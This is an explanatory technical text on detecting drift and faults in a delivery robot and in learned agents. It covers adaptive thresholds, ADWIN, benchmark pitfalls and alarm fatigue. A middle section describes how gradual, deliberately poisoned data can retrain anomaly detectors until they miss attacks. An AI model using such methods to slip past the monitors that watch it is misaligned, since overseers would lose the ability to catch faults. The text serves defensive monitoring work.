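The thresholds so far come from clean runs recorded before the delivery robot started work. Over the following months leaves fall, tyres wear, engineers update the software and pedestrians get used to the robot. A detector that keeps its original reference for normal behaviour therefore raises more and more false alarms. Continually relearning from recent driving reduces these alarms, but the detector can then also come to treat a slowly developing fault as normal, such as a motor that runs slightly hotter every day.

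### Kinds of drift

Researchers call changes of any speed *drift*. The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. New tyres cause abrupt drift. Drift is usually called gradual when old and new conditions alternate and the new ones become more common, as when leaves cover the pavement on more and more days in October. A drive belt wearing out causes incremental drift, because it passes through every stage between new and worn. Winter causes recurring drift. A detector that relearned what is normal over the summer may raise alarms at the first frost, even though it handled frost last year.

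The kind of change also matters. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which familiar behaviours become more or less frequent, from concept drift, in which the behaviours themselves change. If the robot's route has more cobblestones than before, that is data drift. If the council resurfaces a path with asphalt that is more slippery but looks the same in the camera images, that is concept drift.

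The robot can also cause drift by learning. Suppose an update teaches it to take corners wide. The street is the same, but the robot now sees it from new positions and moves differently. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) detects changes in an agent's environment by measuring how many edits turn one sequence of states and actions into another. Such a detector would probably react to the wide corners too, since they change the sequence. When engineers install an update on a known date, they can record new clean runs and reset the threshold before the robot goes out, but there is no such date for an agent that learns while it works.

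Other people and machines adapt too. Once pedestrians learn that the robot always stops, some may step in front of it without looking. The detector's inputs then reflect a real change in the street, caused by the robot's own behaviour.

### The cost of a fixed reference

Many detectors for agents use a fixed reference. For example, *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) compares each episode's average, and its similarity to a summary of the training data, with what was normal in training. This takes little compute and works well as long as conditions match those in training.

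Suppose the delivery robot's threshold is 4.4 standard deviations, which gives about three false alarms a shift. Colder weather that poses no danger can still move the average reading. A move of one standard deviation raises the number of false alarms to about 90 a shift, and a move of two raises it to about 2,250.

Small differences between the calibration data and live data can cause false alarms if the detector adds up evidence over time. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested monitors for safety classifiers on 90 streams without drift. One monitor tracked how often the classifier had low confidence. The rate was 6.1% in the calibration data and 7.3% in the live traffic. The monitor raised a false alarm on all 90 streams, although its settings were meant to limit false alarms to 30% of them.

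A fixed reference can also cause false alarms when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, drew daily batches from the same dataset as the reference for 30 simulated days. The population stability index, a common measure that compares histograms, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, but on only 1.6 days on average with batches of 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares cumulative distributions, averaged less than half a day with alarms. Singh also reports that stricter thresholds reduced false alarms a lot, but the detailed counts for batches of up to 450 records are identical with and without them. The experiment used one dataset, so these batch sizes may not apply to other data.

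### The blind spot of a running average

The simplest adaptive detector compares each reading with a running average. If m is the average, x is the new reading and a is the update rate, then:

new m = m + a × (x − m)

Suppose the reading rises by d at every step. Let g be the gap between the reading and the average. Each update closes a share a of the gap, and the next reading widens it by d:

new g = (1 − a) × g + d

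The gap stops growing when the update removes as much as the drift adds, so that a × g = d. It therefore settles at:

g = d / a

If the threshold is above d/a, the detector never raises an alarm, however far the reading eventually moves.

Suppose the robot's motor temperature normally varies with a standard deviation of half a degree, the threshold is 4 standard deviations, or 2 degrees, and the update rate is 0.001. Ignoring noise, the detector can miss a rise of 0.002 degrees per step, because the gap between the temperature and the detector's baseline approaches 2 degrees but never exceeds it. Over an hour, or 36,000 steps, the temperature rises by 72 degrees.

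A slower update rate reduces the blind spot but prolongs the alarms after a harmless change. If a new motor runs 5 degrees hotter than the old one, the gap takes ln(5/2)/a steps to shrink to 2 degrees:

| Update rate | Fastest steady rise that causes no alarm | Length of the alarm after a harmless 5-degree jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 72 degrees an hour | 1.5 minutes |
| 0.0001 | 7.2 degrees an hour | 15 minutes |
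| 0.00001 | 0.72 degrees an hour | 2.5 hours |
| 0.000001 | 0.58 degrees a shift | 25 hours |

No update rate solves both problems. Even the slowest rate in the table lets the motor heat up by 58 degrees over 100 shifts.

Noise shrinks the blind spot, because a reading can pass the threshold by chance when the gap is just below it. But a drift 40 times slower, at 0.0001 standard deviations per step, leaves a gap of only 0.1. With normally distributed noise, that gap raises high-temperature alarms from about 9 a shift to 14. An operator might not notice the difference, and the motor would still be about 14 degrees hotter by the end of each shift.

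Engineers sometimes try to protect the average by updating it only with readings that caused no alarm. This doesn't help with slow drift, which causes no alarms. It also makes the detector worse at adapting to harmless jumps. If nearly all the new motor's readings cause alarms, the detector learns from almost none of them and may keep raising alarms until somebody resets it.

Resetting the threshold can fail in the same way as updating the average. *Theoretical Grounding of Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Reinforcement Learning Optimizer* (2026) describes a method that sets a new threshold at each stage from a fixed percentile of the scores in a current reference batch. The batch must be normal for this to work. If engineers set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores from the robot's last shift, about 1% of that shift's steps would score above it, whether the shift was safe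 or disastrous.

### ADWIN: a window that adjusts its own length

A running average needs an update rate, and the engineer has to guess it. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which chooses how much history to keep from the data. It works like this:

1. Add each new reading to a window of past readings.
2. Try splitting the window into an older part and a newer part at many different places.
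3. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a cutoff, report drift and drop readings from the old end of the window.
4. Repeat until no split exceeds its cutoff.

While conditions are stable the window grows, which makes its average more precise. After a change it shrinks. For readings between 0 and 1, with n₀ readings in the older part, n₁ in the newer part and n in total, the cutoff is:

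cutoff = √( ½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) )

Here δ limits the probability of a false report. With δ at 0.002, two halves of 500 readings each must differ by 0.17 to trigger a report, while two halves of 50,000 each must differ by only 0.02.

ADWIN has two guarantees if readings are independent. If the true average hasn't changed within the window, ADWIN falsely reports a change at any one check with probability at most δ. If the window can be split into two parts whose true averages differ by more than twice the cutoff, ADWIN shortens the window with probability at least 1 − δ.

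The first guarantee applies to a single check. Menelaus, a software package that includes ADWIN, sets δ to 0.002 by default. At 288,000 checks a shift, that would allow up to 576 false reports. By default, though, Menelaus checks only once every 32 readings, which lowers the limit to 18. The true number is usually much smaller because the cutoff is conservative, but an engineer who can accept only one false alarm a shift should set δ from the number of checks instead of keeping the default. Each false report also discards good data and may start an unnecessary retraining.

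ADWIN can detect drifts that a running average would miss. If a novelty score rises by 0.00001 per step, the averages of the two parts of the window differ by half the total rise across it. As the window grows, this difference grows and the cutoff shrinks. The difference reaches the cutoff after about 11,000 steps, or 18 minutes, when the score has risen by 0.11.

Whether the robot is safer depends on the response to ADWIN's report. If the report goes to a person, the slow rise has caused an alarm. If the software instead responds by discarding the older readings and relearning, the detector accepts the higher scores as normal and the rise continues.

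### How slow change can retrain a detector

The clearest evidence that a detector can learn to accept danger comes from computer security, where attackers may manipulate the data. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studies a detector that learned a research network's usual traffic patterns from past measurements. Trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. It missed about half after the training traffic had changed gradually over three weeks, with each week's change small enough to look ordinary. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examines such manipulation further and develops a defence for this type of detector.

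*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) explains how memory affects the risk for a detector that raises an alarm when an observation is more than a fixed distance from the average of past data. If the average includes all past data, each new observation counts for less than the last, and the amount of misleading data needed to move the average grows exponentially with the distance moved. But the detector becomes slow to follow legitimate changes. If the average includes only a fixed number of observations, the amount needed grows only in proportion to the distance.

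Kloft and Laskov also prove a more reassuring result. If a share v of the data is misleading and the rest stays centred on its old average, the detector's average moves on average by at most:

v / (1 − v) radii

With 5% misleading data, that limit is about a twentieth of the radius, however long the manipulation lasts. This helps if, say, one robot in a fleet of 20 has a fault and all 20 share a reference. If a robot learns only from its own data, a worn motor affects every reading, so v is 1 and the formula gives no limit.

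These studies concern deliberate manipulation that targets the detector's weak spot. Wear on a part is not targeted this way, but the running-average calculation applies to steady drift from any cause.

### Four ways to limit what the detector can learn

Engineers can limit how far an adaptive detector adapts. The table applies four such limits to the motor that heats up by 72 degrees an hour. The motor normally runs at 40 degrees, but this varies with the seasons by up to 15 degrees either way.

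| Restriction | Rise before the alarm | Time to the alarm | Main cause of extra false alarms | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second alarm at 20 degrees from the original reference | 20 degrees | 17 minutes | Weather or new parts outside the planned range | Setting a new original reference |
| The reference can move at most 15 degrees in total | 17 degrees | 14 minutes | The same | The same |
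| The reference changes only after review | 2 degrees | 1.7 minutes | Ordinary changes since the last review | Regular inspection |
| A fixed limit of 80 degrees | 40 degrees | 33 minutes | A limit set too low | Finding a limit that matters |

Detection is fastest with reviewed updates because the reference stays fixed between reviews. Reviewed updates also cause the most false alarms, because a harmless change, such as a warm afternoon raising the motor's temperature by 2 degrees, can trigger the detector when the reference doesn't adjust.

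#### Keeping the original reference

An adaptive detector responds to sudden changes, and a second detector with a frozen reference can run beside it to catch accumulated change. The frozen detector's threshold has to be wide enough for every season, so slow changes smaller than the threshold still go unnoticed. Capping how far a single adaptive reference can move has much the same effect. Both methods give uneven protection. For example, on a cold day when the capped reference has already fallen by 14 degrees, the motor can slowly heat up by 31 degrees before the detector raises an alarm.

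The engineer can reduce this slack by measuring the cause of the drift. If the detector scores the difference between the motor's temperature and the surrounding air temperature, most seasonal change disappears and the cap can be much tighter.

The cap must also be measured from the original reference. If an engineer resets the reference every spring and allows another 15 degrees each time, the total allowance reaches 150 degrees in ten years.

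A detector can miss slow drift even when its reference is frozen. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) added slowly growing errors to the velocity readings of four simulated walking robots. The detectors compared a world model's prediction errors with those from the 300 steps before the drift. Below a certain drift rate they almost never raised an alarm, and slightly above it they nearly always did. This boundary varied with the robot and the detector's settings, but hardly at all with the size of the world model.

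Each run had only 700 steps after the drift began, so the boundary depends partly on run length. With a frozen reference, a drift at half the rate reaches the same size in twice as many steps, so a longer run might have revealed it. With the running average, a slow enough drift stays hidden however long the run is.

Hong also found that no detector flagged errors that rose and fell in a regular cycle, and concluded that periodic drift is fundamentally invisible to this kind of monitoring. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker, because the largest cycle never moved a reading by more than 0.5 units, while a steady drift of 0.001 per step reached 0.7 by the end of the run. The small size of the cycles may explain part of the result, but probably not all of it. In three of the four robots, the most sensitive detectors flagged steady drifts that stayed below 0.5, although in one of those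 three they also raised many false alarms when there was no drift.

#### Updating only after review

A review keeps recent data out of the reference until somebody has checked it. Watching 20 one-minute clips per robot takes 200 minutes per shift for ten robots. Reviewing once a week takes less time but leaves the reference up to a week out of date.

A reviewer can miss slow drift, just as the detector can. If the motor gets a tenth of a degree hotter each shift, this week's data look almost the same as last week's, and the reviewer may approve every update until the motor is 10 degrees hotter. The reviewer should therefore compare new data with the original data as well as with the last approved set.

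*ACORN-IDS* (Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing, 2026) reduces the labour by requiring only a small trusted set of normal data in each new period. Its detector, which monitors computer networks, learns general features of the traffic from a large unchecked stream, but fits the part that scores novelty only to trusted data, including samples kept from earlier periods. Those samples stop it from forgetting conditions that may return, such as winter for the robot.

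The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was on average 62% higher across five datasets than that of the best earlier method that adapts without labels. Fuhrman and colleagues created the changes in normal traffic by grouping existing data into clusters, so the test doesn't show how well the detector handles gradual change over months. Unchecked data can also still influence the detector, because the method sorts the stream into clusters and, while learning features, treats a whole cluster as normal if it contains even one trusted example.

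Kloft and Laskov's analysis includes an emergency version of review, in which the detector returns to a saved safe state and stops updating for a while if false alarms exceed a set rate. Somebody has to decide which alarms are false. If the world has changed, restoring that state also brings the old false alarms back.

#### Limits on outcomes

All these restrictions concern how unusual a reading is, but the operator cares about harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful only if it raises a model's average loss too far above its level in normal conditions. The delivery robot could have fixed limits on motor temperature, braking distance and the smallest gap it leaves to pedestrians. The detector can relearn what is usual any number of times without changing these limits.

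*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) shows why input novelty is a poor substitute for measured outcomes. A model that predicted income from Californian census data had an error rate of 17.1%. Data from Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in Washington, DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

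Cao's method therefore uses unusual inputs only to decide when to check the model's answers, and raises an alarm only if the checked answers are bad. This stops saving labour after a harmless shift, because the inputs stay unusual and the system calls for checks on nearly every answer. An engineer could end the extra checks on the robot by setting the detector to accept the appearance of a snowy street as normal, but only after measuring that the robot still brakes properly there.

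Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, let a monitor adapt to changes in where a model works but not to changes in how often it is wrong there. The monitor compares each error with a set of earlier errors and gives more weight to those from similar inputs. Suppose a tenth of the robot's calibration steps were on cobblestones, where errors above 3 centimetres occur on 10% of steps, compared with 0.1% on asphalt. A new route is half cobblestones:

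| | Share of earlier errors above 3 cm |
|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.1% |
| Weights for the new route | 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.1% |

With the new weights, the monitor allows for more large errors and doesn't count them as evidence of a fault. If the drive belt wears out, errors grow on the same surfaces as before, and reweighting can't account for the increase. The monitor then builds up evidence through bets, as an e-detector does, and raises an alarm. It also raises an alarm if the new surface is too unlike anything in the calibration data.

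In a simulation based on predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, patients became younger and easier to predict. A standard monitor raised a needless alarm, but WATCH did not. WATCH can still raise an alarm after a harmless change in the robot, such as new tyres that grip differently, and somebody then has to approve a new reference. That person should first check whether the change is for better or worse. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) warns that its own monitor, which tracks whether a model's stated probabilities are accurate, can also raise an alarm when they become more accurate.

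Outcome limits work only if the outcome occurs early enough to act on. In Hong's simulations, a one-legged robot with moderately fast sensor drift fell 25 steps after the drift began, before any detector had raised an alarm. It also fell in about half the runs with almost no drift. A limit on how far the robot leans might have given more warning than a record of falls.

Other outcomes take months to become known. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health classifier whose precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while monitors of its inputs did not reliably detect the drop. A monitor that received the true outcomes without delay detected it soon after it began. With a week's delay, the monitor was several steps late, and with a year's delay it raised no alarm before the simulation ended. The robot learns within a tenth of a second how far it moved, but it may not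 learn that it has been cracking kerbstones until the council reports the damage.

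## Testing a detector before it is relied on

Since some harm only becomes known months later, engineers need to find a detector's weaknesses before the robot goes out. They should first freeze the model, the threshold and the rule that groups alarmed steps into events. They can then test the detector in this order:

1. Run it on many hours of normal driving that it hasn't seen, and count the alarm events per hour.
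2. Introduce several families of change, such as sensor faults, jammed parts and slippery ground. Measure how many changes the detector misses and how long it takes to catch the others.
3. Repeat with families that nobody used when choosing the score or the threshold.

Engineers test a detector on clean runs first because they don't have to guess what danger looks like. If the detector exceeds the alarm budget on ordinary streets, they can skip the more expensive tests.

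### Alarms on clean runs

Mittag and colleagues followed their LunarLander benchmark with a study of ACTI in six environments. They trained ten agents in each environment and collected 90 clean runs from each agent. They split these runs into separate sets, using 30 to fit the fifteen detectors, 20 to learn how scores normally change during a run, 20 to set the thresholds and 20 for testing.

On clean runs, fourteen of the detectors raised an alarm on about 5% of steps, and DEXTER with CUSUM did so on 4.2%. These rates follow from the 95th-percentile thresholds, so they confirm that calibration was consistent but don't show that an operator could handle so many alarms. Even if the delivery robot's 14,400 steps with alarms per shift came in bursts of 40, and each burst counted as one alarm, there would be 360 alarms a shift, or 45 an hour. If each person can handle 12 an hour, one robot would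 need four people.

Researchers who test robot arms often count false alarms per run instead of per step. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a false alarm if the detector gives a warning at any point in a successful run. This is closer to what an operator experiences, but the false alarm rate then depends on how long a run lasts.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, tested a detector on four surgical tasks, two in simulation and two on a real robot. Using images from a camera on the robot's wrist, their main model caught 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. Over four trainings with different random seeds, it caught an average of 93.4% of failures and raised false alarms in 4.7% of successful runs. If the delivery robot makes 20 deliveries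 a shift and each counts as a run, a 2.5% rate means one false alarm every two shifts, and a 4.7% rate means nearly one every shift. Engineers who retrain a model should therefore repeat the clean test, even if they use the same data.

### Misses and delay

In OOD-RL-Bench, a LunarLander benchmark, Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 clean runs of one trained agent, then tested them on nine faults with 20 runs per fault. Each run lasted up to 500 steps and the fault began at step 166, which left the detector up to 334 steps to raise an alarm.

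They added five of the faults by editing recordings of clean runs. These were noisy, missing, shuffled or delayed readings, and a sudden shift in the readings' usual range. The agent never saw the edited readings, so the lander in these recordings flies as if its sensors were working. They applied the other four faults during the flight, because the agent's response to them affects where the lander goes next. One was a stuck engine control, and the other three stretched the lander's movements constantly, by a growing amount, or only when the main engine fired.

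The table gives averages over the nine faults. The false-positive rate is measured at a threshold low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps, while the delay is measured at the threshold each detector actually used.

| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Distance to the nearest simulated outcome | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
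| Time-series features | Unusual patterns in recent readings | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | How rare the state was in clean runs | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of several models' predictions | 0.720 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | Error in compressing and rebuilding the state | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average clean state, allowing for normal variation | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
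| Lyapunov divergence | How fast similar trajectories move apart | 0.539 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation from the clean average | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

PEDM was the best at ranking faulty steps above clean ones, but it was the slowest to raise an alarm. Its delay of 271.9 steps would take 27 seconds at the delivery robot's ten checks a second. Many faulty scores were higher than clean scores from the same part of a run but still below PEDM's threshold, which was the highest clean score. When the fault stretched movements only while the main engine fired, PEDM's average delay was the full 334 steps, so it apparently never raised an alarm in the 20 runs.

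When the fault stretched every movement, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 and took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while time-series features had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 27 steps. Most operators would accept the slightly lower AUROC for an alarm 270 steps earlier. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PEDM, though, because most of the other detectors set their threshold at a high percentile of clean scores, which allows more false alarms.

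As in the follow-up, the average delay includes misses, each counted here as 334 steps. An average of about 270 steps could mean a detector catches every fault after 270 steps, or catches a fifth of them within 10 steps and misses the rest. Huang and colleagues report misses and delay separately, with 95.6% of failures caught and an average delay of 0.98 seconds for those caught. For the delivery robot, the most useful figure is the share of faults caught before the deadline for stopping safely.

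A detector that alarms constantly will have a short detection delay, so *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) ranks detectors by delay only if they catch at least 40% of failures and stay silent in at least 40% of successful runs. This is lenient, since a detector could still qualify with false alarms in 60% of successful runs. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical-reasoning tests, counts a detection as correct only if the agent reported nothing before the change. Engineers who use this rule should keep the period before the change equally long in every trial, because a longer period gives more chances for a false alarm.

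Testers also need to decide when the detection delay starts. Zollicoffer and colleagues measure it from the first step at which the novelty is observable, so a detector isn't penalised for not flagging a seized wheel bearing while the robot is parked.

### Scores that rise in every run

Suppose the delivery robot's novelty score rises gradually during every shift because the motor gets warmer. An engineer injects a fault a third of the way through a test shift and compares the scores from before and after the fault. Nearly all the later scores are higher, so the AUROC is close to 1, even if the detector doesn't respond to the fault.

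*Matched-time comparison* avoids this mistake. The engineer also records a clean run from the same starting conditions and compares the faulty run's scores after the fault with the clean run's scores at the same steps. If the fault has no effect on the scores, the AUROC is 0.5.

In the LunarLander benchmark, the Lyapunov detector had an AUROC of 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared scores within the same run, but only 0.539 when they compared scores at matched times. PEDM fell less, from 0.935 to 0.874, and remained the best detector. When the researchers took runs with no faults and labelled every step from 166 onwards as faulty, the Lyapunov detector still reached 0.812.

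The follow-up repeated the test on clean runs, and eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, appeared to find a nonexistent change. A separate check found that all fifteen also responded to the real faults, so comparisons within a run would have exaggerated these eight detectors' ability to detect faults, though they did have some.

Researchers can also credit a rise in scores to the wrong part of a design. In a pilot study with a single agent and no matched comparison, giving the detector the action the agent had taken as an input seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09. With matched times and ten agents per environment, the gain was 0.01.

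A similar problem affects recordings of machines. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) reports that many anomalies in a widely used Yahoo dataset come near the end of the recording, possibly because many systems run until they fail. A program that labels the last point as an anomaly is therefore very likely to be right. Nasvytis and colleagues start each fault at a random time, so a detector can't exploit a fixed starting step. This doesn't remove the effect of rising scores, because later steps are still more likely to be faulty.

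Even in a matched-time comparison, a detector can succeed by noticing the consequences of a live fault rather than the fault itself, because the faulty run and its clean twin take different paths after the fault. In the LunarLander benchmark, kernel density was best at detecting the stuck engine control, with an AUROC of 0.919, because the lander soon ended up in unusual states. Kernel density might do worse on a robot that compensates for the fault and stays in familiar states.

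### Changes that nobody tuned for

If an engineer adjusts a detector until it catches jammed wheels, testing it on more jammed wheels won't show how it handles anything else. For this reason, *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) proposes using three datasets: normal data, one kind of outlier for adjusting the detector, and another kind for testing it.

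Detectors with many adjustable settings are especially at risk of overfitting. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) suggests that they can fit artificial outliers, such as random noise, too closely and then fail on other kinds. In its image tests, detectors tuned on normal data alone sometimes did better than detectors tuned on outliers that benchmark designers had chosen as helpful.

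Testing a detector on only one family of faults can hide how poorly it does on another. In Nasvytis and colleagues' tests, PEDM's AUROC was at least 0.90 for every severe disturbance in CartPole, all of which were either constant or random from step to step. When they added a new kind of noise, correlated over time, to the agent's observations, PEDM's AUROC averaged only 0.59 across three control tasks.

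Researchers can also bias a test in a detector's favor by choosing severe faults. In the LunarLander benchmark, PEDM's AUROC for stretched movement was 0.608 at the mildest setting and 0.927 at the strongest. In the follow-up, before testing any detector, Mittag and colleagues chose the settings by measuring how much each fault changed the run. Nasvytis and colleagues set their noise levels by how much reward the agent lost, about 1%, 25% or 50%, which also shows whether a change matters to the task.

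But strict selection can leave out difficult faults. Of the 54 combinations of fault and environment in the follow-up, 15 failed the selection, some because a higher setting reduced the effect or made the simulation unstable. Only four faults qualified in all six environments, and the main results use only those. Delayed readings and changes tied to one action, the two hardest faults in the LunarLander benchmark, each failed the selection in four environments. PEDM's average AUROC was higher in the follow-up, at 0.917, but that may be because the faults were easier.

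The strongest precaution is to keep the test secret from the people who build the detector. The American defence research agency DARPA did this in its SAIL-ON program. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes the program's Monopoly tests, which used a library of about 45 to 50 novelties. The organisers changed the game partway through a series, sometimes subtly, such as by biasing a die. They occasionally released a few novelties to help the teams improve, then used others for the next evaluation.

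*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent evaluator's results for one agent in this program. The agent detected about 90% of easy and medium changes to attributes in the game, but only 32% of medium and hard changes to how the game was represented. An overall average would hide this weakness, so engineers should report results for each family of changes separately.

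Even a secret test becomes less reliable if engineers use it repeatedly. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, evaluated random scores with several metrics on six benchmarks. A single set of random scores reached 90% of the best real detector's result on at most 11% of recordings, even with the most lenient metric, but reporting the best of many attempts inflated some of the results. Engineers do much the same if they try 50 settings on a test and report the best. If all 50 settings were useless and each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 92%.

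### Which number to use for which decision

| Metric | Decision it supports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC with matched times | Which scores are worth developing | The threshold, the delay and the number of alarms |
| False-positive rate at 95% detection | Whether catching nearly every step of a known fault is affordable | Unknown faults, and how soon the first alarm comes |
| Delay, and the share caught before the deadline | Whether the robot can respond in time | False alarms |
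| Alarm events per hour on clean runs | Whether people can handle the alarms | Whether the detector catches anything |

Kernel density had the best AUROC for the stuck engine control, but its false-positive rate at 95% detection was 51%. PEDM's rate averaged 37.8%, which would produce false alarms on about 109,000 steps in a normal shift. Even its 0.8% rate on the fault where it did best would produce 2,300.

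These rates don't predict how many false alarms the robot would raise in use. Engineers can find the threshold for 95% detection only after they have seen the scores a fault produces, and each fault gives a different threshold. In use, the robot has to apply a single threshold to faults that weren't in the test. The 95% target is also stricter than many operators need. If a wheel jams for ten seconds, one early alarm may be enough.

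A common scoring method called *point adjustment* counts every step of a fault as detected if the detector flags any one of them. As Lyu recounts, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores can get a nearly perfect F1 score this way. Suppose a detector alarms at random on 1% of steps, and a recording has 10,000 normal steps and one fault lasting 500. The detector raises about 100 false alarms and flags about 5 faulty steps, for an F1 score of about 0.02. It has a 99% chance of flagging at least one faulty step, in which case point adjustment counts all 500 as detected. This raises its precision to about 500 out of 600 and its F1 score to about 0.91.

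Counting whole faults is still reasonable if the engineer also counts false alarms as events and checks whether a random detector would do as well. To choose between detectors for the delivery robot, the engineer can set each one to produce the same number of alarm events per hour on clean runs, then compare the share of each fault family that each detector catches before the deadline. AUROC is more useful earlier, when there are many possible scores and nobody has set a threshold.

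### What simulated faults leave out

In the follow-up, Mittag and colleagues chose the step at which each fault began, and they acknowledge that their simulations didn't include real sensor noise, worn hardware or several faults at once. The delivery robot's drive belt might slip only on wet turns with a heavy parcel, so engineers who tested the belt, the rain and the load separately would never see it slip.

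Tests on a physical robot are closer to real use, but engineers still have to cause many of the failures themselves. Huang and colleagues used 90 natural failures and 230 induced ones, which they caused by, for example, forcing the gripper open or adding drops of blood to the camera images. Induced failures let them test rare problems, while natural ones show how the robot's controller goes wrong in practice. Engineers should report results for the two separately. If their overall detection rate of 95.6% weights every failure equally, a detector could reach it while catching only 84% of the natural failures.

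A simulation also can't show how often a fault will occur on the street. Mittag and colleagues' detectors scored finished recordings, so their alarms never changed what the agent did next.

Engineers can fill some of these gaps by running the detector on the delivery robot for several weeks and recording its alarms without acting on them. They would learn how often it raises alarms in real weather and crowds, and might record a few natural faults. But because the robot wouldn't stop or call anyone in response to an alarm, they wouldn't learn how pedestrians respond to a robot that keeps halting, or how long the person on call would keep taking its alarms seriously.

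## Keeping people responsive to alarms

The person on call for ten delivery robots will probably answer the first few alarms quickly. After fifty that turn out to be sun glare or a flapping awning, they may take longer to check the video, dismiss some alarms without looking, or mute the detector. This decline in responsiveness after many alarms that needed no action is called *alarm fatigue*.

Some people match their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so if one alarm in 20 is real, they answer about one in 20. If they can't tell which alarms are real, they miss about 95% of the real dangers and still spend time on false alarms.

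### Compliance and reliance

Silence from a detector also carries information. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* means getting on with other work while it is silent. Too much reliance is also dangerous, as in the 2018 Uber crash, where the operator was inattentive. If compliance and reliance were independent, false alarms would reduce only compliance and missed alarms would reduce only reliance.

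*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students in four groups. The students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. These failures occurred in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. One group had no help and another had a perfect voice alarm. The third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

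Students took 0.41 seconds to respond to a true alarm when their alarm was perfect and 0.37 seconds when it was prone to misses. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds students took with no alarm at all. They still confirmed 93% of the true alarms, so they were probably checking the gauge first rather than ignoring the alarm.

The false alarms also reduced reliance. Even while the alarm was silent, these students tracked the target worse than students with the perfect alarm, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. They could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, since this alarm never missed a failure and they knew in advance which kind of error to expect. Misses reduced reliance without slowing responses to alarms. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage overall than misses, although the difference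 in tracking between the two groups with imperfect alarms could be due to chance.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes during simulated drone flights. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

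The groups in the student experiment were small. Of the 72 alarms from the false-alarm-prone system, 40 were real, whereas the robots' operator may find that only one alarm in 27, or one in several thousand, is real. Checking a gauge takes a second or two, while working out what a distant robot has run into may take minutes.

### Hospital wards

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive-care units for 31 days. The units had 77 beds in total and treated 461 patients. The monitors raised more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. A patient brushing their teeth, for example, can disturb the signal enough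 to make it look like a dangerous rhythm.

Many of the true alarms needed no action either. Excluding the alarms from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, the monitors raised 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, an abnormally fast heart rhythm. Only 12 of these episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died, so muting this type of alarm would have been a serious mistake.

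Drew and colleagues counted alarms, not nurses' responses, so their study doesn't show how much the false alarms slowed anyone down. Investigations of deaths provide more direct evidence. In a case publicised in 2010, a monitor raised several low-heart-rate alarms before a patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

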